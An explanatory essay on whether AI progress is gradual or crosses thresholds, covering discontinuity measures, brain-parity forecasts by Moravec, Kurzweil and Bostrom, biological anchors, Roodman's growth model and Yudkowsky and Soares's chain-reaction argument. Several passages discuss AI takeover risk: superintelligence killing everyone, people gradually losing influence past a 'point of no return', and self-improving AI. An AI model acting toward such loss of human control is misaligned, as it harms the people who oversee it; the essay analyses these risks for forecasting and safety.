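# Thresholds and gradual progress in thinking about AI risk

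## What a threshold is, and what gradual progress is

Much of the thinking about risks from artificial intelligence (AI) centres on events. Some writers forecast a "singularity", a point after which machines improve themselves too fast for people to follow. Others try to name the year in which computers will match the brain, or wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though there is no agreed test for it. AI companies and governments define danger levels and promise to act when a model reaches one. All of these rely on the idea of a threshold, which is a level of some quantity at which behaviour or consequences change in kind, whether or not the quantity itself jumps.

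The other way of thinking starts from measurement. When researchers plot what the best AI models can do against time, the capability curves mostly rise fairly steadily, though the rate differs between skills and sometimes changes. On this view people should expect similar progress to continue, possibly very fast, with no single day that divides the time before dangerous AI from the time after it.

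The two views can be reconciled, because a quantity can rise smoothly through a threshold. Much of the disagreement about "sudden" AI progress comes from people answering different questions.

### Measures, abilities and consequences

Someone who asks whether AI progress is sudden might be asking whether some measure of it, plotted as a curve, rises smoothly or jumps. They might be asking whether models go in one step from hopeless to reliable at a particular task, such as writing a working thousand-line program. Or they might be asking whether consequences such as lost jobs, cyberattacks or accidents build up over years or arrive together. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

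A pot of water heating on a stove is a familiar example. In BoxSand's *Phase transitions*, a set of physics teaching notes, the water warms from 20 °C to 100 °C, then begins to turn to steam while the thermometer stays at 100. The change from liquid to steam is sharp, but the temperature never jumps. Someone who had only the readings between 20 and 90 °C could extrapolate the temperature very well but couldn't learn from them that the water would turn to steam.

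A rising river shows the difference between a measure, the point where something new starts to happen, and the point where harm begins. The US National Weather Service's *Definitions and General Terminology* (2019) defines "stage" as the height of the water above a fixed reference level, which is the measure. "Bankfull stage" is the height above which the river spills over its lowest natural bank. "Flood stage" is the height at which the rise begins to affect lives, property or commerce. It need not equal bankfull stage, since a river can spill into an empty meadow for a while before it affects anyone. A town behind a permanent levee may have no damage at a height that would cause minor flooding elsewhere, and have its first damage at the moderate level, so the harm comes more suddenly even though the water rises no faster.

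The same manual defines an "action stage", the height at which people begin to prepare for possible flooding. People chose that height to give themselves time, and the water need not behave any differently there. Many of the danger levels in AI policy are likewise triggers, stated levels or events that oblige a company or government to do something. A trigger can be useful even if there is no real threshold at the same level.

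Steady progress on one measure of a technology can produce a sudden jump on another. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a survey of 38 technological trends for AI Impacts, examines the record speed for crossing the Atlantic. Ocean liners had raised it gradually for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were getting faster too, but they couldn't affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, they averaged around four times the liners' best speed. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had had the range, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships. The jump in 1919 was much larger because planes had become faster during the sixteen years it took them to reach the necessary range. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks that anyone plotting rocket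 speeds beforehand could plausibly have predicted it.

### Training, benchmarks and jagged ability

To ask the same questions about AI, we need to know what people measure. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one in stages. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the numbers when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure at this stage is pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text that developers held back from training. A lower loss is better.

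Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. The reward for tone or helpfulness has to come from human preferences, but a program can often check answers in mathematics and code, which makes these subjects well suited to the method. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

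Researchers use benchmarks to compare finished models. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes the typical benchmark as a "grab-bag of tasks" with a scoring rule, such as the fraction completed. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. Suppose a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than the last one, which is 60 more problems. The new model may be much better at mathematics, or it may have gained a single skill that 60 fairly similar problems required. The score is the same in both cases, and the only way to tell them apart is to look at which additional problems the new model solved.

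AI ability is also "jagged", far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. The *International AI Safety Report* describes systems that excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. In a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI help substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites this experiment as direct evidence of the pattern. A good average can hide such failures. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), which traces the term to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, describes networks trained on a small artificial prediction task. Their average error on ordinary inputs was less than a thirtieth of the cutoff the researchers had set, yet on some specially constructed inputs their probabilities were off by about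 25 percentage points.

Jaggedness can cause gradual progress to have abrupt consequences. If a job needs ten skills, a machine that has nine of them cannot do it alone, and by the time it gains the tenth, the other nine may be far beyond human level. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to go anywhere. Bicycle safety could then leap when the cars become common. AI Impacts doesn't find the argument very strong in general, because it assumes that a machine has to replace a person all at once. Usually people can give the machine the work that needs the nine skills and do the rest themselves. How far that holds will differ from job to job, and depends on workplaces as much as on AI.

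### The size of a jump

AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure well above what past progress would lead one to expect, and sizes it by the years of past progress it equals. Suppose an index of AI ability has been gaining 10 points a year, and a new model lands 25 points above the trend line for its release date. The jump is worth 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 years. In general:

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{value the trend predicts for that date}}{\text{past progress per year}}$$

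AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a larger example. A measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now at 800. The trend predicted 610, so the new value is 190 units above it, a discontinuity of 95 years. Because the calculation subtracts the time that has passed, a measure that stalls for a century and then returns to its trend in a single jump has a discontinuity of zero.

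The researchers record only jumps of at least ten years, and call a jump large if it is at least a hundred. The 2007 jump in computer chess, which AI Impacts puts at a little over five years, is too small to count, and the 2.5-year jump above would be too. This is a demanding standard for a field as fast as AI, because ten years is longer than the time between the first GPT model, in 2018, and the models of late 2026. AI could make a single advance that most people would find shocking, and this rule could still classify it as "no discontinuity".

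AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero, because a leap from zero is not interesting on its own. The first scooter was an infinite leap in the number of scooters, and the first AGI would be an infinite leap in the number of AGIs.

How far a jump departs from the past trend depends a good deal on how one draws that trend. Grace's survey includes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against a straight or exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. For this reason, the researchers label a jump "robust" only if it departs clearly from a well-established trend.

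A trend break is a lasting change in the slope of a curve, with or without a jump. The made-up index shows how it differs from a discontinuity and from a rise that is merely steep:

| Year | Steady (10 a year) | Discontinuity (25-point jump in year 2) | Trend break (25 a year after year 2) | Steep but smooth (25 a year throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 125 |
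| 2 | 120 | 145 | 120 | 150 |
| 3 | 130 | 155 | 145 | 175 |
| 4 | 140 | 165 | 170 | 200 |

The jump would make the news in year 2, but by year 4 the index that jumped is below the one with the trend break. The steep index is higher than both without departing from its trend, so anyone preparing for a level of 165 should care mostly about the slope.

Jumps and breaks often occur together. Fifteen of Grace's trends had a fairly sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. In a recent AI example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that its index combining many benchmarks has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models of the older type. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports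 a one-off jump as well as the steeper slope. Soon after a trend shifts, the data can't show whether it has jumped or changed pace. AI Impacts waits for two surprising points in a row before it starts a new trend.

Speed and continuity are separate matters in the debate over "takeoff", the transition from AI with modest influence to AI far beyond human ability. If AI speeds up AI research, each step might come only slightly faster than the one before. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to the people living through it.

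### Why the same curve can look straight or abrupt

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 1,024 after five years. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, its curve looks nearly flat at first and then very steep. It reaches 32, about 3% of the chart's height, in the first two and a half years, and covers half the height in the last six months.

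A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 takes as much room as the step from 512 to 1,024, and data with a constant doubling time form a straight line. If $y = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$, where $d$ is the doubling time, then $\log_2 y = \log_2 y_0 + t/d$, a line with slope $1/d$. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a line bends only when the growth rate changes. A trend break is therefore easier to see on a logarithmic chart than on a linear one.

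The steep rise on the ordinary chart is not a threshold. It appears at the right-hand edge wherever the chart ends, so the present looks like the moment when everything took off. If the chart ran for another five years, the quantity would pass a million, the old rise would shrink to a thousandth of the new height, and a new one would appear at the edge.

Switching to a logarithmic axis doesn't reliably help readers. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the same curve of deaths on either an ordinary or a logarithmic axis and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. About 84% of those who saw the ordinary axis answered correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse forecasts. By contrast, *Anticipating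 trajectories of exponential growth* reports that people extended exponential growth more intuitively when it appeared as a straight line, as it does on a logarithmic axis. The findings may conflict partly because American deaths in April 2020 were no longer growing at a constant rate. Sevi and colleagues asked 2,500 Canadians about confinement policy and found that the choice of axis made essentially no difference to their views.

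Measuring AI progress poses a deeper difficulty, which no choice of axis removes. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra warmth anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one more point on an AI index is always the same amount of extra ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index, which rises in a roughly straight line, with "time horizons", the length of task a model can complete, which curve upwards. It argues that these are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither measures ability itself. Rankings mostly survive this objection, because a model that scores higher is probably still better. Claims about shape are weaker, because whether progress looks "smooth", "accelerating" or "slowing down" depends on the scale. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether a model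 can now find a flaw in a bank's software, or how much money thieves then take.

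## Singularity dates and brain parity

An exponential curve has no special point, so a forecaster who wants a date from one has to choose a level and find the year the curve reaches it. Forecasters arrived at most of the well-known dates for human-level AI this way, usually using an estimate of the brain's computing power as the level. The curves were often fairly good, but the levels were much less reliable, as was the assumption that something would happen when a machine reached them.

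### Good and Vinge

The idea of an intelligence explosion came before attempts to date it by extrapolating trends. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, starting what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good based his threshold on this argument, not on a trend, and he set it higher than necessary, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to start the process.

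Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good as thinking it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Vinge himself expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for about thirty years, so he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it, and he expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution.

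Predicting a date from a hardware trend requires knowing how much hardware is enough. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where participants disagreed about this. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Most expected parity in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed. If so, the computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

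### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec had the most influential estimate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts with the retina, because it is a piece of nervous tissue whose job robot vision programs can roughly copy. It seems to detect edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so:

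$$\text{retina: } 10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions a second}$$

$$\text{brain: } 10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions a second}$$

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, which had just beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. At chess, Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is a weak check, because Moravec gives no independent reason for that efficiency, and a different efficiency would have fitted a different brain estimate.

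Moravec's date also depended on the price of hardware. He thought that nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he based his date on when powerful enough hardware would cost about $1,000. A robotics researcher's computer in 1998 managed about 5 × 10⁸ instructions a second, which was too slow by a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. Computers had recently been doubling in power every year, and at that rate the gap would close in about 2016. At one doubling every eighteen months it would close in about 2024, and Moravec wrote "before 2030".

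Moravec's earlier dates depended heavily on the price he assumed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from 1978, he thought that ten years might be enough to close the gap with the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his estimate in the early 1970s was 10¹² operations a second, which he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach in ten years for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10¹³, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. It rose to 10¹⁴ when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Over the whole period his requirement rose a hundredfold, or less than seven doublings, while the budget fell by a factor of more than a million, or at least twenty halvings. Most of the delay therefore came from the change in what he thought people would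 pay, rather than from his estimate of the brain's computing power.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower bound on the brain's computing power and estimated an upper bound by counting signals. About 10¹¹ neurons, with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, give roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Bostrom compared these figures with the best supercomputers instead of cheap computers. The fastest in late 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so he expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speeds doubled every twelve or eighteen months. AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for access. Software was also needed, and Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that in about fifteen years neuroscientists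 would understand enough about how the brain learns.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for one human brain. For ten billion people, the total is 2 × 10²⁶.

He then fitted a curve to the computing power that $1,000 had bought during the twentieth century. The doubling time had itself been shrinking, from three years early in the century to about one year at the end, so he used an exponential whose rate of growth is also exponential:

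$$\log_{10}(\text{calculations a second for \$1,000}) = 6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} - 11$$

The formula gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023, roughly the capacity of one human brain, and about 10²⁶ for 2049, roughly that of all human brains combined. Kurzweil agreed that hardware wouldn't be enough without software, which he expected to come mainly from copying the brain's design with ever better scanners. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expects human-level AI in 2029.

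The other date, 2045, comes from his book *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, so it will add 10²⁶ calculations a second each year, which matches all living human brains. Kurzweil didn't think this was a profound enough change to be the singularity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, so each year's new machines will have a billion times the power of all human brains, and he placed the singularity then. AI Impacts can't find a reason why everything should change at a billion times the power of all human brains rather than at parity with them. It also notes that Kurzweil never compares the speed of progress in software with that in hardware, so his argument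 doesn't show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

Kurzweil wrote that, mathematically, the growth curve has "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the singularity would look like a rupture only to people who couldn't keep up. He described it as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. But how steep an exponential looks depends on the scale of the chart, so the curve's shape couldn't have given him 2045. He chose that year because he projected that the machine intelligence created in it would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

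Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has objected that we shouldn't expect a hardware trend to continue unchanged after machines overtake people. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts his argument that minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if they still took a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. If he is right, the sixteen years between 2029 and 2045 are the least reliable part of Kurzweil's forecast.

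### How much the brain estimate matters

Later work did not settle on a number. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. The method he trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Based on this method, he finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently. All of these figures assume the right software, which "may be very hard to create".

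The top of Carlsmith's main range is 10,000 times the bottom. That is $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ doublings, or about 27 years if hardware performance doubles every two years. In 2020 Carlsmith listed a chip, the V100, that did about 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost about $10,000, or about 10¹³ operations a second for $1,000. The table projects this figure forward at two growth rates.

| Operations a second assumed to match the brain | Doublings needed after 2020 | Year $1,000 buys it, doubling yearly | Year $1,000 buys it, doubling every two years |
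|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 0 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 3.3 | 2023 | 2027 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 11.0 | 2031 | 2042 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 13.3 | 2033 | 2047 |
| 10²¹ | 26.6 | 2047 | 2073 |

The last row reflects a view that someone has actually argued for. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses a critic who puts the brain at 10²¹ or more and concludes that computers won't match it this century.

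Kurzweil thought that errors in the brain estimate hardly mattered, because even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by only a few years. This is true if hardware keeps doubling every year or faster, but it has improved somewhat more slowly than that, so the same error moves the date further. His formula gives about 10¹⁵ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2020, a hundred times what the price of the V100 implies. It predicted the V100's performance for the price in about 2013, so it seems to have been about seven years too early, though the comparison is rough because there are different ways to count operations.

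### What happened at parity

Machines have now passed most of these levels. According to Moravec, several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, exceeding Moravec's figure for the brain within the period he had forecast. He reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in that postscript or in another from 2008. By 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, at about 4 × 10¹⁷, had exceeded Bostrom's upper bound and reached about twenty times Kurzweil's figure for a brain.

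No milestone in AI coincided with any of these moments. Moravec never expected anyone to use a supercomputer in place of a person, and his own date was for cheap machines. That is a fair defense of his prediction, but it implies that matching the brain's speed doesn't do anything by itself.

The forecasts still deserve some credit. Moravec argued that AI had stagnated because researchers' computers had stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, and that it would take off as researchers got more computing power. Many of his colleagues thought that fully intelligent machines were centuries away. As of late 2026, "the 2020s" looks like a much better guess than "centuries", and more computing power is one of the main reasons. In an exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the argument implied that the field should give supercomputers to a few researchers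 and fire the rest (Hanson and Moravec 1998). AI companies have since come fairly close to giving a few researchers supercomputers.

Moravec himself also pictured progress as gradual. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and social interaction among the peaks, and computing power as water slowly rising over it. In this picture, machines match one ability after another, and they match the last ones at roughly 10¹⁴.

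### From running a brain to training a model

Machine learning exposed a gap in the parity argument. A computer fast enough to run a mind is useless until someone produces the mind, which modern methods do by training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Training supplies the missing software by using computing power and data to produce programs that nobody knows how to write by hand.

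In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on this idea, usually known as "biological anchors". Cotra asked how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative model, and used biology to suggest a range of answers. The smallest anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty-two years. The largest is all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending to produce a probability for each year instead of a single date.

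Cotra counted AI as transformative if it made the world economy grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. A 2021 report from Open Philanthropy puts her probability of such AI by 2100 at about 80%. She gave even odds of it arriving by around 2050.

A distribution over 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations is an improvement on "10¹⁴ by 2030" because it shows the uncertainty that the single estimate hid. It also doesn't treat any one level of hardware as the threshold. But it still depends on a guess about which abilities a given amount of training will produce, and biology gives only loose guidance on that.

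### A growth curve that reaches infinity

Unlike Kurzweil's curve, one kind of growth curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense, meaning it reaches infinity at a specific date. Suppose the economy takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on. The doubling times add up to twenty years, by which point the economy has doubled infinitely many times. This happens whenever a quantity's growth rate rises in proportion to some power of its size.

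Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model of this type, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Output rises from $1.6 billion a year, which is four million people living on $400 each, to about $74 trillion in 2019. In the model it becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way. The figures along Roodman's simpler trend line imply roughly

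$$\text{output} \propto (2047 - \text{year})^{-1.8}, \qquad \text{growth rate} \approx \frac{1.8}{2047 - \text{year}}$$

so growth is about 18% a year in 2037 and passes 30% in about 2041.

The same work can therefore give several dates for reaching a finite level. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, calculates that Roodman's projection implies transformative AI in 2037, though he advises against using it that way. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043.

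Recent growth is a problem for all of them. For 2019 the formula gives growth of about 6.4% a year, but output had taken nineteen years to double, a rate of under 4%. Roodman found that nineteenth-century growth was faster than his model predicted, and that growth since 1990 has been slower. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020, and the day has now passed. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. According to Vox, he takes the result as "a sign of instability in the human trajectory", with AI as the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

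### Milestones in automated research

More recent forecasters have mostly stopped asking when computers will match the brain. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario whose milestones are stages in the automation of AI research. The first is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the programming of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The scenario places this in March 2027, and AI that surpasses the best human researchers later that year. These levels are much closer to Good's than to Moravec's, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose them for their effect on further progress. They are also easier to watch for, since a company can measure how much of its research AI is doing long before AI does all of it.

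Forecasters who give dates can answer much of this criticism by saying that a date is shorthand for a distribution. Vinge gave a range of twenty-five years. Bostrom explained in 2008 that he had been making the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that all things considered he put the chance below 50%. AI 2027 was named after the year its forecasters thought most likely at the time, and their medians were somewhat later. A single year is easier to remember and compare than a curve, and giving one commits the forecaster to a claim that can turn out wrong.

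I find no fault with that as far as it goes, but a single year leaves out what people often need most.

Someone whose median is 2045 may still put 10% on 2030, and that 10% may be reason enough to prepare now. A distribution over dates also assumes there is an event that can be dated. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that it could come years before economic growth speeds up. He added that this point would probably be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence over the future, rather than a single day.

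## The case for real thresholds

The best-known defenders of thresholds, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accept that many capability curves are smooth. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that the world should stop trying to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because it would almost certainly kill everybody. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they grant that the length of task AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially for several years. They don't find this reassuring, because smooth causes can have abrupt effects.

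### Neutrons

Their example is a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Starting from $N_0$ neutrons, the number after $n$ generations is

$$N_n = N_0 \, k^n$$

For a pile of uranium that starts with 1,000 neutrons:

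| Multiplication factor | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | about 21 million |

Adding a little uranium moves the factor from 0.99 to 1.01. Each nucleus splits just as it did before, but the reaction dies out at 0.99 and runs away at 1.01. The threshold is at exactly 1 because the same multiplication happens repeatedly, so a tiny difference in the factor changes the result by several hundred million times.

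How soon anyone notices depends on how far the factor is above 1 and how long a generation lasts. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also in the supplement, the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining reaction in 1942 at a factor of 1.0006. At that factor, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations, compared with 35 at 1.02. Fermi's reaction also couldn't sustain itself without the small share of neutrons, under 1%, that come out seconds late, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. At 1.02 it would no longer have needed them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "America would have a Chicago Exclusion Zone" if some unforeseen effect had pushed the pile to 1.02 before anyone could throw in material to absorb the neutrons.

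Engineers can cross a threshold slowly and under control if they know where it is and stay close to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers don't know where their thresholds are or how close they have come to them. But the physics can't show that AI has thresholds, so Yudkowsky and Soares need arguments about intelligence to show that.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The argument they rely on most compares people with our nearest relatives. It has five steps:

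1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Ours are three or four times as large, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring, but they have no extra module for engineering.
2. Our ancestors' brains became larger and better in small steps.
3. Humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing remotely like a tenth of that.
4. Somewhere along a series of small steps, then, general ability rose enormously.
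5. If that happened with brains, it could happen with AI.

Yudkowsky is struck by how many abilities came together. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, but much the same brains turned out to be capable of metallurgy and nuclear physics, which it had never selected for. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a long online exchange, he infers from this that a small change can make some designs for a mind vastly more general.

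Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher on the other side of that exchange, thinks the comparison fails because evolution selected for survival and reproduction in a particular environment, not for general ability. Traits that aren't being selected for can change very quickly once they happen to become useful. AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful at every stage. If general ability helps, they will look for it early, get a weak version first and improve it from there.

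Yudkowsky replied that this gives a reason why AI *might* develop differently, but doesn't justify treating smooth progress as the default. He argued that whatever evolution was selecting for, it found humans by making modest changes to an ape, so designs of that kind exist and AI developers could come across one. He conceded that modern training produces a shallower generality by absorbing huge numbers of patterns, and that this could take AI some way down a different path.

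The reply is convincing about what is possible but much less so about what to expect. Developers who found such a design might start from a system that was already widely useful, which would make the remaining step smaller than the one from ape to human. The fifth step also depends on how much of the gap between apes and humans lies in individual brains. A person who grew up without language or teachers would be nowhere near building a rocket. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) discusses how much of the gap to credit to individual intelligence and how much to accumulated knowledge. AI models get a great deal of that knowledge from their training text at the start. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI as they did for us.

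Increasing size alone has not so far separated one AI model from all the others as humans separated from the other apes. The supplement gives 1.5 billion adjustable numbers for GPT-2 and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which came out four years later. That thousandfold growth amounts to five or six enlargements, each as big as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved a lot, and Yudkowsky thinks many abilities seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky and Soares say that for one model to separate from the rest might take one more enlargement, or a new design and another decade of research.

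Unlike the nuclear example, this argument requires a jump in capability. General ability would have to rise far more in one stretch than expected from the changes in size and design.

### The last missing part

One explanation for such a jump is that general intelligence needs several parts, all of which have to be good enough before the whole works. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI may be missing long-term memory, or the ability to keep learning from experience. Once developers supply the last part, the system could improve abruptly even though that part was a modest advance. They think there could be a dozen candidates for the missing part, and that nobody can tell in advance which one matters.

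Whether this is right depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a system has ten parts, and each has a quality between 0 (absent) and 1 (perfect). If performance is the product of the ten, then nine perfect parts and one absent part give

$$1^9 \times 0 = 0$$

and supplying the tenth takes the system from useless to perfect. If performance is closer to the average, the same nine parts already give 0.9, and the tenth adds little.

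People can often replace a missing part with something worse, so the zero is unusual in practice. A model without long-term memory can keep notes in a file, or a person can remember things for it. If the substitute is half as good as the real part, the product is still 0.5, and the real part only doubles it. Steam engines developed rather like this. The early ones worked, though they wasted most of their fuel and could do little except pump water, and engineers improved them for decades before one could pull a train.

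Yudkowsky thinks this pattern is less common than people suppose. He points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His example from AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version wasn't good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, but the second was. That does look like a threshold in usefulness, but it is weaker evidence of a missing part, because the first AlphaFold had already surprised researchers by how well it did.

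Christiano agreed that individual projects often leap ahead when they learn a trick they were missing. He didn't expect this at the leading laboratories, which have already found most of the easy improvements. Yudkowsky answered that a company may leave a promising design small until an exciting result persuades its board to spend $100 million on it, and the full-sized version may then be far ahead of everything before it. This is less likely if several rich companies are already trying every plausible idea at a large scale, though it could still happen with an idea that everyone has neglected.

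### The feedback loop

A threshold might also not require a jump, because AI that designs better AI could set off Good's intelligence explosion. If each improvement led on average to more than one further improvement of the same size, progress would grow on its own, like a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor above the critical point. Below that level, AI would speed up research by a limited amount, but people would still have to keep it going.

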